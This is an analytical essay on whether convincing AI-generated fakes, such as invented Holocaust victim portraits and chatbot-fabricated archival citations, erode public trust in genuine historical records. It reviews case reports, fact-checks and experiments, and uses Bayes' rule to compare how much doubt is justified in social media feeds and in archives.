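# Does plausible AI-generated content erode trust in historical sources?

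## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A historical source is any document, image, recording or object that people use as evidence about the past. Generative AI, software that produces new text, pictures, sound and video on request, can imitate many such sources. Several memorial institutions have warned that convincing imitations, besides fooling some people, gradually lead the public to doubt genuine records too. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, gave this warning in a paper it published with the World Jewish Congress. The paper, *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), lists "the gradual erosion of public trust in authentic records" among the threats that AI poses to the record of the Holocaust.

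Much of the experimental evidence that bears on this warning comes from studies of how deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or images that falsely present someone or something as real) affect trust in news, especially on social media. A large part of the question is whether those results also apply to historical sources, such as a diary in an archive's reading room.

### The argument and its later versions

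Makhortykh distinguishes the production of false evidence from the loss of belief in real evidence. In the first case, someone fabricates a survivor's testimony or a speech by Hitler, and an audience believes it. Loss of belief doesn't require a successful fake, because knowing that AI can generate or alter content may be enough to make people more likely to doubt real evidence and survivors' experiences. A Holocaust denier would then only need to suggest that genuine archival footage came from an AI system.

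That passage contains two mechanisms. The first is a change in the public at large, as people who know about AI fakes become warier of everything. The second is the liar's dividend, the advantage a person with something to deny gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The term comes from two legal scholars, Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*. The paper separates the liar's dividend from the other harms it surveys because the liar denies a real event, whereas the usual deepfake depicts one that never happened. A liar can support the denial in two ways. He can make a fake that seems to contradict the accusation, which is risky because someone may expose the forgery, or he can call the genuine recording a deepfake. The latter tactic becomes more credible as people learn about deepfakes, so the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". If that is right, it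 is a problem for memorials and schools, because teaching people about fakes is one of their main remedies.

The UNESCO argument was a conjecture in 2024. Makhortykh wrote that knowledge of AI "may" increase disbelief, and that false suspicion of archive footage "might possibly" prompt a broader rejection of evidence. The passage cites Chesney and Citron and a magazine essay by Claire Leibowicz as support. The paper's reference list contains no experiment on loss of trust in genuine records.

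Later versions of the claim are firmer. In early 2026 the Arolsen Archives, which hold the most comprehensive collection on the victims of Nazi persecution, signed an open letter with German concentration camp memorials and other institutions. The signatories write that users already "increasingly question even authentic historical documents", but they give no figures. *The Death of History* (Ferguson and Levin, 2026) goes further and calls the tools that once exposed Holocaust denial "powerless against AI and the algorithm".

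The object of trust also differs between versions of the claim. In the UNESCO paper, it is authentic records. In UNESCO's announcement of the paper, *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*, which the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) carried, it is "trust in experts". The signatories of the open letter fear for the credibility of memorial sites, archives, museums and research institutions, while Makhortykh (2026), in *The Mnemonic Paradox*, writes of "undermining trust in historical facts". A person can lose trust in one of these and still trust another. Someone may doubt a particular photograph of a camp without doubting that the camp existed, or accept that it existed but distrust the museum.

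### Five links

For the warning to be true in the form UNESCO gave it, five things have to hold:

1. People meet plausible AI content.
2. Those who are not fooled by it still become unsure.
3. The doubt spreads to genuine items.
4. It reaches archives and other historical sources.
5. It adds up over time.

Any of these five links can fail while the others hold, so the conclusion can be unlikely even if each link is likely. If each link had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold would be about 33%. The links are probably not independent, so this figure is only an illustration.

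Plausible AI content is AI-made material that an ordinary viewer has no obvious reason to reject. Warkus (2026), in *Wenn die Wahrheit egal ist*, a German article on AI pictures in history documentaries, describes an AI-generated scene of a Boston tavern in December 1773, where men in capes and three-cornered hats plot revolt by candlelight. Nothing in the scene looks wrong at a glance. An obvious fake is false material that most viewers reject on sight. Roland Meyer gives a possible example in Inside IT's *Wie generative KI unser Bild der Geschichte verändert* (2026), which is clips of Karl Marx lecturing on surplus value. Marx died in 1883, twelve years before the Lumière brothers presented their cinematograph to the public.

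Whether AI-generated content seems plausible or obviously fake depends on who sees it. DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (2025) reports that many social media users recognise fake pictures of Auschwitz while others take them for real. The same is true of text. In *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938. The chatbot gave the wrong author and then, just as confidently, a reference in Goebbels' diary that turned out to be real. In a later session it wrote that the diary did not mention the book. Waddington, who already knew the material, caught the errors but suspects that a student might well have missed them.

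The first link fails if most of the AI-generated falsehoods people see are obvious, or if few people see any. People certainly have opportunities to see them. In *Protecting Holocaust memory in the age of AI*, IHRA's secretary general, Küchler, observes that younger people increasingly first encounter the Holocaust in social media feeds. In a 2025 survey by Makhortykh and Victoria Vziatysheva, 18.6% of American and 12.7% of German respondents had used chatbots to find information about it. Neither point establishes how much of what people saw was false. The UNESCO argument does not depend entirely on this link, though. If awareness of fakes is enough to cause doubt, a person who has only heard about deepfakes on the news can lose trust in historical sources without ever seeing one.

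Recognising a fake does not necessarily make people feel unsure. They might shrug it off, or become more confident in their ability to spot fakes. The warning holds only if nearly being fooled makes them wonder what other fakes they have missed.

Spillover is doubt that spreads from a fake to genuine items or to other sources, and it can happen without AI. In a television interview in January 2020, the Auschwitz survivor Eva Schloss said that some photographs of the camp's liberation could not be genuine because they showed no snow. AAP's *Auschwitz survivor's comments misrepresented as Holocaust denial* documents that many people who commented on a clip of the interview treated it as evidence that the Holocaust never happened. Doubt spread from a few photographs to the event itself, although some of the commenters may already have been deniers.

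A milder kind of spillover can occur wherever AI and human work appear together. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon book reviews, draws on earlier research into the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed with human-made content. Amazon buyers often cannot verify who wrote a book, so they may suspect any book, including one by a human author. This spillover does not occur if people doubt only the item they suspect or the account that posted it.

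Historical sources differ from most posts and product listings in having provenance, the documented origin and custody of an item. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) teaches from the diary of a 16-year-old Japanese schoolgirl who wrote about the Battle of Saipan in 1944. She kept the diary as a homework assignment, her family had it privately printed in 2019, and Sand translated one paragraph for the class. A reader can ask who wrote the diary, who printed it and who translated it. An archive is an institution that keeps historical sources together with records of where they came from, so that people can ask such questions long after the writer has died. A picture in a feed often has no such record. People may well distrust the feed but still trust the archive, in which case the fourth link fails. Some might even turn to archives more often.

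"Gradual erosion" implies that trust declines over time. Yves Kugelmann, a board member of the Anne Frank Fonds, the Swiss foundation that looks after Anne Frank's legacy, predicts in Jmore's *Is AI Enhancing or Denigrating Holocaust Content?* that in ten years "you won't know what is true". For that to happen, the doubt caused by one fake must last until people see the next. If the doubt fades within days, or if people get used to fakes as they did to retouched photographs, trust could stay roughly the same even after a thousand exposures.

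### Why lower trust can be an improvement

Researchers can measure trust in two ways. They can survey people about how much they trust a source, which is stated trust, or observe whether people visit it, cite it, pay for it or accept its answers, which is reliance. A student might tell a pollster that museums are trustworthy, then take every date in an essay from a chatbot. That student has high stated trust in museums but relies on the chatbot.

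Neither measure shows whether the trust is deserved. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." Her example is the investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and left their savings with him. She wants people to trust the trustworthy and no one else. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, adds that misplaced trust is valuable mainly to people in the business of duping others. A student who stops accepting chatbot answers about *Der Giftpilz* has lost some trust and is better off for it.

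An average fall in trust can reflect better discernment or more general doubt. Discernment is the ability to tell genuine items from false ones, while general doubt is a greater readiness to call any item false, whether or not it is genuine. Imagine 100 wartime photographs, 80 genuine and 20 AI-made, and two viewers who at first believe them all, so each judges 80 correctly. After some practice, the first viewer rejects 15 fakes and 5 genuine photographs, and now judges 90 correctly. The second rejects 20 at random, 4 of them fake and 16 genuine, and judges only 68 correctly. Both now accept 80 photographs instead of 100, so a survey that recorded only acceptance would show the same fall in trust for each.

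Viewers often have little discernment. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted deliberately difficult pictures into real and AI-made. They were right 54% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) found general doubt when it asked participants which way they lean if they cannot decide. In the group that had judged everyday scenes, 70% leaned towards "AI-generated", as did 89% of a group that had judged more specialised scenes. The participants had just spent a session looking for AI images, which probably raised these figures.

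Training can shift either quantity. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) starts from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, in which training made people better at catching AI images but also more likely to reject real ones. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), short tips about specific visual flaws improved detection without this side effect. Learning about fakes can therefore make people more likely to doubt genuine pictures, but this appears to be avoidable.

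### How to read an experiment on trust

Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people and use random assignment, meaning that each person is picked by chance to watch either a deepfake or a harmless clip. The people who watch the harmless clip are the control group, and their answers indicate what the others would have said without the deepfake. Any differences between the groups in age, politics or earlier suspicion are due to chance, and in large groups they are usually small. If the deepfake group then reports clearly lower trust in news, the deepfake is the likely cause. An ordinary survey cannot establish this, because people who see many fakes may also spend more time online or may have been distrustful to begin with.

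Different studies use different scales, so a drop of half a point is hard to interpret by itself. Researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (s.d.), a measure of how widely the answers vary. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one s.d. of the average. If the s.d. on a seven-point scale is 1.5 and the deepfake group averages 0.3 points lower than the control group, the effect is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2 s.d. About 58% of the control group then trust news more than the typical person in the deepfake group does, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

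An indirect effect is the part of an effect that a statistical model attributes to an intermediate step. Suppose the deepfake raises uncertainty by 0.5 points, and among people who saw the same clip, each extra point of uncertainty goes with 0.4 points less trust. The indirect effect is then 0.5 × −0.4, or −0.2 points. It can be negative even when the two groups end up with the same average trust, because another effect of the deepfake may offset it. An indirect effect is also weaker evidence than a difference between groups, because the experiment randomized only who saw the deepfake, not how uncertain they felt. A suspicious temperament could produce both the uncertainty and the low trust.

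## Establishing what AI-made historical material people meet

The first link in the argument is exposure to plausible AI content. Fact-checkers, journalists and memorial staff have documented many examples since 2024. Most belong to one of four kinds:

- invented people and scenes
- genuine biographies with invented pictures
- altered copies of genuine photographs
- invented references to archival documents

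One post can combine several of these. They differ in how much of the item is true, so a reader would have to check different things to find the false part.

### Invented people and scenes

In July 2025 Facebook users shared the story of "Henek", a violinist who supposedly had to play in a camp orchestra while other prisoners walked to the gas chambers. The picture showed a gaunt man with a violin and emaciated figures behind him. *AI images of Holocaust violin players circulate online*, a fact-check by Keating and Gkogkou for the news agency AFP, found that both the man and the picture were inventions. One post had drawn more than 12,000 likes and 5,000 shares. Other posts told similar stories about "Eliska Varga", "Miriam Grünbaum" and several different-looking men all named Eli Weiss.

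A patient viewer could have found some of the picture's errors, such as a figure with three fingers and a violin string that disappears. Recognizing others took specialist knowledge. The prisoners wear belts, which real prisoners did not have, and many are shirtless, although real prisoners had to be clothed for roll call.

The story is harder to dismiss than the picture, because almost all the camps had music of some kind. The Auschwitz Museum replied that the orchestras there did not play while people went to their deaths, and that their main job was to play for columns of prisoners marching to and from work. Jacek Lachendro, a historian at the museum, was more cautious. He told AFP that some accounts mention the men's orchestra in Birkenau playing as newly arrived Jews went to the gas chambers, but that this was not the rule. The fake therefore exaggerates something that some accounts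 contain. A reader who learns only that Henek is a fake might doubt those accounts too, though Keating and Gkogkou do not report anyone doing so.

AI-made historical material covers many subjects besides the Holocaust. *History being rewritten with AI images of The Beatles, Auschwitz liberation* (Williams, 2025) found invented Beatles recording sessions circulating alongside an invented liberation scene in January 2025, months before the museum's first warning. By July 2026, according to DW's *Why are "historical" AI videos so popular?* (2026), the fakes included images of ancient Pompeii and surveillance footage of the Chernobyl disaster. Marina Amaral, an artist who colours black-and-white photographs, warned in Hürriyet Daily News' *Fake AI history photos cloud the past* that such fakes often show events from before photography or moments with few records, and that people may accept them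 as fact. Knowing when photography began lets a viewer rule out a photograph of ancient Pompeii, but it doesn't help with Auschwitz, where only a handful of genuine photographs from inside the camp survive from the war years.

### Genuine biographies with invented pictures

Helena Waterman-de Jong was a Dutch Jewish woman whom the Nazis deported to Auschwitz in 1942. The Auschwitz Museum posted her biography on Facebook with a grainy photograph. Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media* reports that in May 2025 a Facebook page named "90's History" published a reworded version with a polished AI portrait in place of the photograph. Anyone who looked up her name would have found a real victim, and might have concluded that the portrait was real too.

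More often the biography is partly false as well. Summers (2026), in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait*, showed one such post to its subject, Peter Kraus, a retired obstetrician in Queensland. The boy in the picture did not look like him and lacked the glasses he wore at that age. The caption gave the wrong year and country of birth and placed him in Auschwitz, but his family's train had turned away from the camp after a bomb destroyed a bridge. "It is made up, but not totally," Kraus said. Kraus could correct the post because he is alive and had written a memoir, but Olga Horak, who survived five camps, died in 2024, so her grandson had to correct the post about her.

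Many victims have nobody to do this for them, so checking depends on records. The fact-checking outlet Provereno compared several posts with the victims' database of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust remembrance centre. Its report, EDMO's *Holocaust for Sale* (2025), gives the example of Bluma Kestenberg, whom the posts described as born in Kraków in 1928. The database lists two women of that name, born in 1889 and 1909. The names in such posts often came from real victims, while the dates, places and circumstances of death were fictional.

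Corrections can go wrong too. A widely shared image of a curly-haired girl on a tricycle is presented as Hannelore Kaufmann, a 13-year-old from Berlin who died in Auschwitz. In July 2025 AFP reported, in CP24's *‘Incredibly offensive’: Holocaust AI fakes spark alarm*, that according to Yad Vashem a Hanni Lore or Hannelore Kaufmann had lived in western Germany and died in Sobibor. Six months later, in another AFP story, *Clickbait and ‘AI slop’ distort memory of Holocaust*, Lehn and Yvon reported that there was no record of her ever having existed. They may have meant only the girl as the post described her, but a reader could still conclude that a real victim was invented, which is the kind of mistake the memorials fear.

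Captions, like biographies, can lend credibility to AI-made material. In June 2026 social media users shared an AI image that supposedly showed a Bengali woman carrying a British merchant in 1903. Lead Stories' *Fake Photo Labeled With Recycled Caption* (2026) traces the wording to earlier posts of a different, genuine photograph from that year. Anyone who searched for the caption would therefore find older posts about a real picture, which would make the fake seem better established than it is.

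### Altered copies of genuine photographs

A black-and-white photograph from 1944, held by the Imperial War Museums, shows pupils of Fen Ditton Junior School in Cambridgeshire saying grace before their morning milk. In August 2026 an X account posted a sharp colour version made with an AI tool. *Real 1944 Photo Is AI-Enhanced, Colorized* (Thompson, 2026) compares the two images. In the original, sunlight has washed out the faces of the children in the back row, and the tool filled in features for them. It also replaced an assortment of cups with identical white ones, with rolled rims like those of disposable paper cups, and sharpened the lettering on a wall poster without making the words legible.

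Thompson ran the colour version through Sightengine, a program that estimates whether an image comes from AI, and got a result of 99%. That result is reasonable for the file, but the children, the classroom and the prayer were all real. A careful user who had only the colour copy and the detector could easily conclude that someone had invented the scene. Altered copies can therefore create false doubt in a way that wholly invented pictures don't, because people may extend a correct suspicion about the copy to the original.

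Some pages also took the Auschwitz Museum's posts and altered the portraits of Holocaust victims with AI, without telling their readers. Pawel Sawicki, the museum's spokesman, told AFP that one altered portrait of a Polish man showed an Asian man instead. The museum can publish the original beside the altered copy, but some families have no surviving originals. Camp guards confiscated the photographs belonging to Chajka Brander, who was 100 years old in 2025 and had lost her whole family in the Holocaust. Her granddaughter told AFP that Brander no longer remembers what her father looked like.

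### The Auschwitz images from May 2025 to August 2026

The Israeli Russian-language outlet Newsru.co.il exposed the practice on 20 May 2025, without naming the Facebook pages responsible. Two days later the Auschwitz Museum issued its first warning and called the portraits "a profound act of disrespect". According to EDMO, Sawicki also warned that once invented victims are in circulation, people could allege that the real ones are invented too. The museum reported two pages to Facebook's owner, Meta, which answered that the posts broke none of its rules. On 6 July the museum warned again, this time about Henek.

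AFP found at least a dozen pages and groups making the posts, many with administrators in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Some had taken over older accounts with Western followers, including that of the Two Pennies, a pub in north-east England. Martin Degeling of AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms, said the motive was money. Facebook pays selected creators for posts that attract reactions, and posts about the Holocaust reliably do.

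Individual posts earn small sums. Provereno cites an estimate of about $0.0065 for each like, comment or share. A successful post by "90's History" had 9,600 likes, about 1,270 comments and 970 shares, which would earn about $77 at that rate. Provereno could not confirm that the page was in the payment scheme. A BBC investigation published in August 2025 traced many of the images to creators in Pakistan. One account holder there claimed to have earned $20,000 from several such schemes, a figure the BBC could not verify. Another Pakistani creator said that a page with 300,000 followers earns $1,000 a month and that a view from the West is worth eight times as much as one from Asia. He did not make Holocaust images himself and did not know what "Holocaust" meant when the reporter first used the word.

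The two investigations differ on how organised the trade is. The BBC describes a network of creators who work closely together. Provereno looked for a coordinated network but found separate ventures that copied one another's successful posts. They may have looked at different pages. Either way, the creators seem to have chosen the Holocaust because it draws traffic. In one instructional video the BBC saw, a creator asked a chatbot for key historical events to post about, and the Holocaust was one of the answers.

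Meta's reply to the BBC was similar to its reply to the museum in May. Meta said the fake images did not violate its content policies, but several of the pages had broken its rules on impersonation and on trading pages. It removed those pages for breaking these rules, so other pages could still post the same pictures.

The German memorials' open letter followed on 13 January 2026. It attributes the posts to "content farms" that want clicks and to people who want to dilute or revise the history of Nazi crimes. Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, told AFP that the second group's posts include pictures of well-fed prisoners, which suggest that the camps were not so bad. Later that month Iris Groschek, a historian at the Hamburg memorials, told AFP that TikTok had replied to the letter but none of the American companies had. The posts continued,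 and on 9 August 2026 the Auschwitz Museum called on platforms to restrict Holocaust stories with AI-generated illustrations, which it said "replace authentic historical evidence with fiction". Later that month Summers found that some of the fake portraits of Australian survivors were labelled "AI content" and that many had no label.

### The evidence that users doubt genuine photographs

The Dachau memorial introduced the open letter on its website by saying that users "increasingly doubt even authentic historical documents". The English text of the letter, which the Arolsen Archives also signed, uses the milder "increasingly question". The German version, which GedenkstättenForum (2026) hosts, uses *anzweifeln*, which can mean either. The signatories describe several kinds of fake, such as reunions between prisoners and liberators and children crying behind barbed wire. They cite no study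 to show that users' doubt is growing and give no example of a genuine document that a user rejected. They may well be right, since their staff deal with the public every day, but readers cannot check the claim from the letter.

The most direct testimony comes from Sawicki, who told the BBC that the museum had begun to get comments on its own Facebook posts along the lines of "oh, this is an AI-generated photograph". UNESCO predicted this effect, and Sawicki is in a position to see it. However, this is a single remark, and he did not give a count of the comments or name a photograph. It also does not show whether the commenters were sincere, were already deniers, or had earlier seen an altered copy of the same picture.

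A memorial could measure this fairly easily by taking, say, 500 of its genuine photographs on Facebook and counting the comments that call them AI-generated, year by year from 2021. A rise after 2024 would support the letter with a rate rather than an impression, though it would not show what the majority of viewers, who don't comment, thought.

Case reports like these show that people encounter AI-made historical fakes, but they are poor evidence of how often, because fact-checkers tend to pick posts that have already spread widely. They also cannot isolate an effect on trust, since nobody knows what the same people would have believed without seeing the fake.

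### How common the posts are and who recognises them

In *AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte*, Benjamin Possin made a more systematic count for the Hamburg memorials. It covers 50 AI images and 50 AI videos about concentration camps, all posted on Facebook between 1 June and 7 August 2026. Possin first searched for Neuengamme, a camp near Hamburg, then added posts suggested by Facebook's algorithm or found through more general searches. The sample isn't random, and Possin limited the number of posts from the most active accounts.

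None of the 100 posts had gone viral. Half had 115 likes or fewer, and the most popular had 2,307. The Henek post had roughly a hundred times as many likes as a typical post in this sample, so the famous cases are a poor guide to the rest. At Provereno's estimated rate, a post with 115 likes, four comments and five or six shares would earn about 80 cents, so the business depends on volume. Possin also sees the problem as the number of posts rather than the reach of any one of them. The sample alone came from 60 accounts. Some of the likes may have come from bots, in which case the human audience was even smaller.

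Possin also notes that a new account's feed filled with AI content after a short search, though not all of it concerned the Nazi period. People who show an interest in the subject can evidently come across a lot of this material quickly. Neither Possin's count nor the press reports show how much reaches people who never search for it.

How plausible the posts are depends partly on their format. Most of the still images imitate ordinary photographs, and 61 of the 100 posts are in black and white. The videos look more like feature films, with smooth camera movements and dramatic lighting, and in 16% of them the prisoners speak English. A viewer who thinks for a moment has good reason to reject a sound recording of English-speaking prisoners in a Nazi camp, so many of the videos are closer to obvious fakes than the images are.

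Meta had labelled 52% of the images on Facebook as AI-generated, but only 16% of the videos. About 40% of all the posts had no sign that they were AI-generated, even counting watermarks and user warnings in the comments that Facebook ranked as relevant. Users had pointed out the AI in one post in five.

That last figure doesn't measure how many people recognised the fakes, because some people recognise a fake and scroll on. The median post also had only four comments, so there were often few people who might have objected. Likes don't show whether people were fooled either. AFP describes a TikTok video with more than 74,000 likes that shows rosy-faced prisoners lying in comfortable bunks. Its title states that the creator had asked AI to show life in Auschwitz, so many of the people who liked it presumably knew it was AI-generated.

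Controlled tests give a clearer figure, such as the 54% correct in Pavão's experiment, but their conditions differ from those on Facebook. The pictures were harder to judge than those in an average feed, which lowered the score. Participants also knew that some pictures were AI-made and were asked to find them, which would have raised it. Someone reading a sad story on Facebook has neither the warning nor the task, but does have a caption, an account name and sometimes a sceptical comment to go by. The 54% is a fair indication that people can't reliably identify good AI-made pictures by eye, but it can't be applied to camp photographs or video.

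Specialists have an advantage, though it may be shrinking. In October 2024 Amaral and another specialist told AFP that they could still recognise fake historical pictures by looking, citing signs such as extra fingers and a Wright brothers' plane without a propeller. By 2026 the fact-checkers were relying heavily on other methods, which most people who see such a post will not use. Summers used Meta's and Google's verification tools and asked relatives, Lead Stories found a hidden watermark from OpenAI, and Thompson had the museum's original.

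### Invented archival references

Chatbots can also produce false evidence about the past by citing documents that don't exist. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to estimate which piece of text is likely to come next. It writes by choosing a likely piece, adding it to the answer and estimating again.

Suppose a student asks a language model to locate a letter from 1943 in a county archive that labels its items in the form MS 14/3/27, meaning collection 14, box 3, item 27. The model has learned this pattern from the many footnotes in its training data, but that data may contain the label of this particular letter only once, or not at all. After "MS 14/" almost any small number is plausible, so the model generates one, then a slash and another number. If the collection has 40 boxes of 100 items each, 4,000 labels look equally convincing, and at most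 one belongs to the letter. The rest belong to real documents about something else, so the student may find an unrelated item under the label.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archives hold records of wars and prisoners, warns in its notice *AI-generated archival references* that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, names two inventions, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. Chatbots do sometimes indicate that no information exists, so the ICRC goes too far when it writes that they always produce an answer and cannot do this. For example, ChatGPT gave Waddington the false answer that Goebbels' diary contained no mention of *Der Giftpilz*. A chatbot that searches an online catalogue while it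 answers may also return a real catalogue number, but real and invented references look the same to the reader.

The best-known figure on how often AI-generated material reaches archives comes from the Library of Virginia, which estimates that ChatGPT generated 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Sarah Falls, who heads the library's services to researchers, told Vergano only that some of these questions include invented citations, but people sometimes misreport the 15% as the share about imaginary documents. The estimate comes from one library and excludes questions asked in person or by phone.

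Even a small number of invented citations can take up a lot of staff time. If someone asks for a book that does not exist, a librarian can search many other libraries' catalogues and be fairly sure there is no such book. But a letter or court record exists in one copy, which might be in an uncatalogued box or under another name. Falls said it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

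Gizmodo's *Librarians Aren't Hiding Secret Books From You That Only AI Knows About* reports Falls as suggesting that people don't seem to believe librarians who tell them that a record does not exist. This is weak evidence, because Gizmodo relied on Vergano's article, which has Falls's remark about the difficulty of proof but nothing about disbelief. The ICRC seems to have met this suspicion or to expect it. In its notice, it assures readers that a missing reference does not mean that it is withholding information, and offers other explanations, such as an incomplete citation or a document held by another institution.

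A user who believes the chatbot over the archivist trusts the chatbot too much and, as a result, the archivist too little. He has not become more sceptical in general, but the archive still loses his trust, and this happens directly rather than through doubt spreading from social media. When the archivist accurately tells him "we have no such document", he hears a refusal. The Library of Virginia will probably tell users that it must limit the time its staff spend verifying references. That is understandable, but an archivist who stops searching after an hour will find it harder to persuade such a user that there was nothing to find.

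## Working out when plausible fakes give reason to doubt genuine sources

A visitor to the Auschwitz Museum's Facebook page who suspects that a genuine photograph is AI-made is mistaken, but the suspicion may still be reasonable. That depends on how closely fakes resemble genuine photographs and how common fakes are where the visitor found the picture. Bayes' rule, a theorem for updating a probability given new evidence, combines these two quantities.

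### A worked example

Before looking closely at a picture, a viewer can estimate the chance that it is genuine from where it appeared. The viewer then looks, and the picture seems authentic. Bayes' rule gives the revised chance:

P(genuine | looks authentic) = P(looks authentic | genuine) × P(genuine) ÷ P(looks authentic)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the probability that the picture is genuine given that it looks authentic. The divisor is the share of all pictures, genuine and fake, that look authentic.

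The numbers in this example are invented. Genuine photographs look authentic to the viewer 95% of the time, and the rest look suspicious because of, say, odd shadows or clumsy retouching. Plausible fakes look authentic 90% of the time and obvious fakes only 5%. Fakes make up 20% of the pictures in a social media feed and 0.1% of those in an archive, where all the fakes are plausible. The table gives the results for 100,000 pictures in each place.

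| Where the viewer is looking | Genuine pictures that look authentic | Fakes that look authentic | Chance that an authentic-looking picture is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed with obvious fakes | 76,000 | 1,000 | 98.7% |
| Feed with plausible fakes | 76,000 | 18,000 | 80.9% |
| Archive with plausible fakes | 94,905 | 90 | 99.9% |

Before looking at a picture in the feed, the viewer could be 80% sure it was genuine. When the fakes are obvious, looking raises this to 98.7%, but when they are plausible, it adds less than one percentage point. Looking adds almost nothing in the archive either, but the viewer can be confident there because few fakes get in, even if no one can spot them.

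Plausible fakes therefore justify some doubt about pictures from the feed and almost none about those from the archive. A textbook editor who took 20 authentic-looking pictures from the feed would print about four fakes. If editors took the 20 from the archive instead, about one textbook in fifty would contain a fake. But four out of five authentic-looking pictures in the feed are genuine, so a viewer who dismisses them all is wrong about four times as often as one who believes them all.

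The 90% is invented, but the example is close to how well people do with difficult pictures. Participants in Pavão's experiment were right 54% of the time. If they did equally well on both kinds of picture, they accepted 54% of the real ones and 46% of the AI-made ones. In the same feed, a viewer that accurate could be 82.4% sure of a picture that looked authentic, hardly more than in the example.

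### Where the estimate can go wrong

The contrast between feed and archive helps only a viewer who knows where a picture came from, and people often repost archive photographs without a credit. If half of the uncredited pictures a viewer sees come from the archive and half from the feed, about 10% are fake, and an authentic-looking one has a 90.4% chance of being genuine. A genuine archive photograph therefore deserves less confidence when it appears without a credit.

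The contrast also weakens if fakes enter the archive. If plausible fakes made up 1% of the archive's pictures, the figure would fall from 99.9% to 99.1%, and at 5% it would fall to 95.3%. Doubt rises by almost as much as the share of fakes because viewers can't filter them out by eye.

Viewers don't know the true share of fakes in a feed. Possin counted AI-made posts for the Hamburg memorials but not genuine ones, so that count can't be used to work out the share. Someone who had read many warnings might believe that 60% of the feed was fake, and would then give an authentic-looking picture only a 41% chance of being genuine. Their reasoning would be sound, but it would start from a bad estimate. UNESCO suggests that awareness of AI alone can make people doubt real evidence, and this could be how it happens. People would also doubt genuine sources in the archive if they applied their estimate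 for the feed there, even though fakes are 200 times rarer in the archive.

The example treats every picture as either genuine or fake, which doesn't suit altered copies. A viewer of the colour version of the Fen Ditton school photograph would need one probability that the children are genuine and another that the cups are.

### What a rejected fake implies about the rest

A viewer who notices a figure with three fingers in the picture of Henek, the invented violinist, learns that the feed contains fakes and that at least one was detectable. The viewer could then trust the other pictures less or more.

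The viewer's trust would fall if they concluded that other fakes had gone unnoticed. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) suggests in its introduction that once people realize how well deepfakes can deceive, they may trust all online videos less, even genuine ones. Trust would rise if the viewer concluded that anyone who caught this fake would also catch the others, and that whatever still looks authentic is therefore probably genuine.

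The right conclusion depends on the share of fakes the viewer catches. A viewer who has spotted 19 fakes has missed about one if they catch 95% of fakes, but about 171 if they catch 10%. The viewer's experience is the same in both cases, and they can't work out their catch rate from it because they don't know which fakes they took for real. The fakes people notice are also likely to be the least convincing, so they are a poor guide to the quality of the rest.

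That makes confidence hard to defend, but people seem prone to it. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a research review, cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability. Suspicion can also go too far. One clumsy fake is evidence that somebody is making clumsy fakes, but by itself it gives little reason to infer that there are many good ones.

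The philosopher Rini (2020) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that when information channels fill up with "obvious garbage", people stop assessing what they find there and believe whatever fits their worldview. If so, even fakes that fool nobody could do damage. But people who do this would still accept genuine records that fit their worldview, so a survey of average trust could easily miss the change.

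### Fallis on the information in recordings

Fallis (2021), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the information that videos carry. On his account, a video of an event carries the information that the event happened if such a video is more likely to appear when the event happened than when it didn't. The higher the ratio of those two likelihoods, the more information the video carries. Deepfakes lower this ratio by making it more likely that a video will show something that never happened. The ratio also falls for genuine videos if viewers can't tell them from fakes.

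In the worked example, the corresponding ratio is how often genuine pictures look authentic divided by how often fakes do. It is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, when the fakes are obvious, and 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, when they are plausible. At a ratio of 1, looking at a picture would not help to tell whether it was genuine. Fallis is therefore right that plausible fakes can remove most of the evidence that a picture's appearance used to provide. However, the ratio is 1.06 in both the archive and the feed, while the justified doubt is 0.1% in the archive and 19% in the feed. A loss of information in his sense leads to serious doubt only where fakes are common or someone already has another reason for suspicion.

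The ratio also depends on the viewer's knowledge. A specialist who knows that camp prisoners did not wear belts might accept only 30% of the plausible fakes. For that specialist, an authentic-looking picture in the feed would have a 92.7% chance of being genuine.

In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) accept that deepfakes reduce the information in recordings but deny that the threat is serious. They compare photographs to animal signals. Harmless milk snakes have the same bright stripes as venomous coral snakes, and predators keep avoiding the stripes as long as mimics don't become too common. Cheating can stay rare among animals because sender and receiver want the same outcome, the signal is physically hard to fake, faking leaves the sender worse off than honesty, or other animals punish cheats. Atencia-Linares and Artiga find all four in photography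 and expect fakes to remain a small minority.

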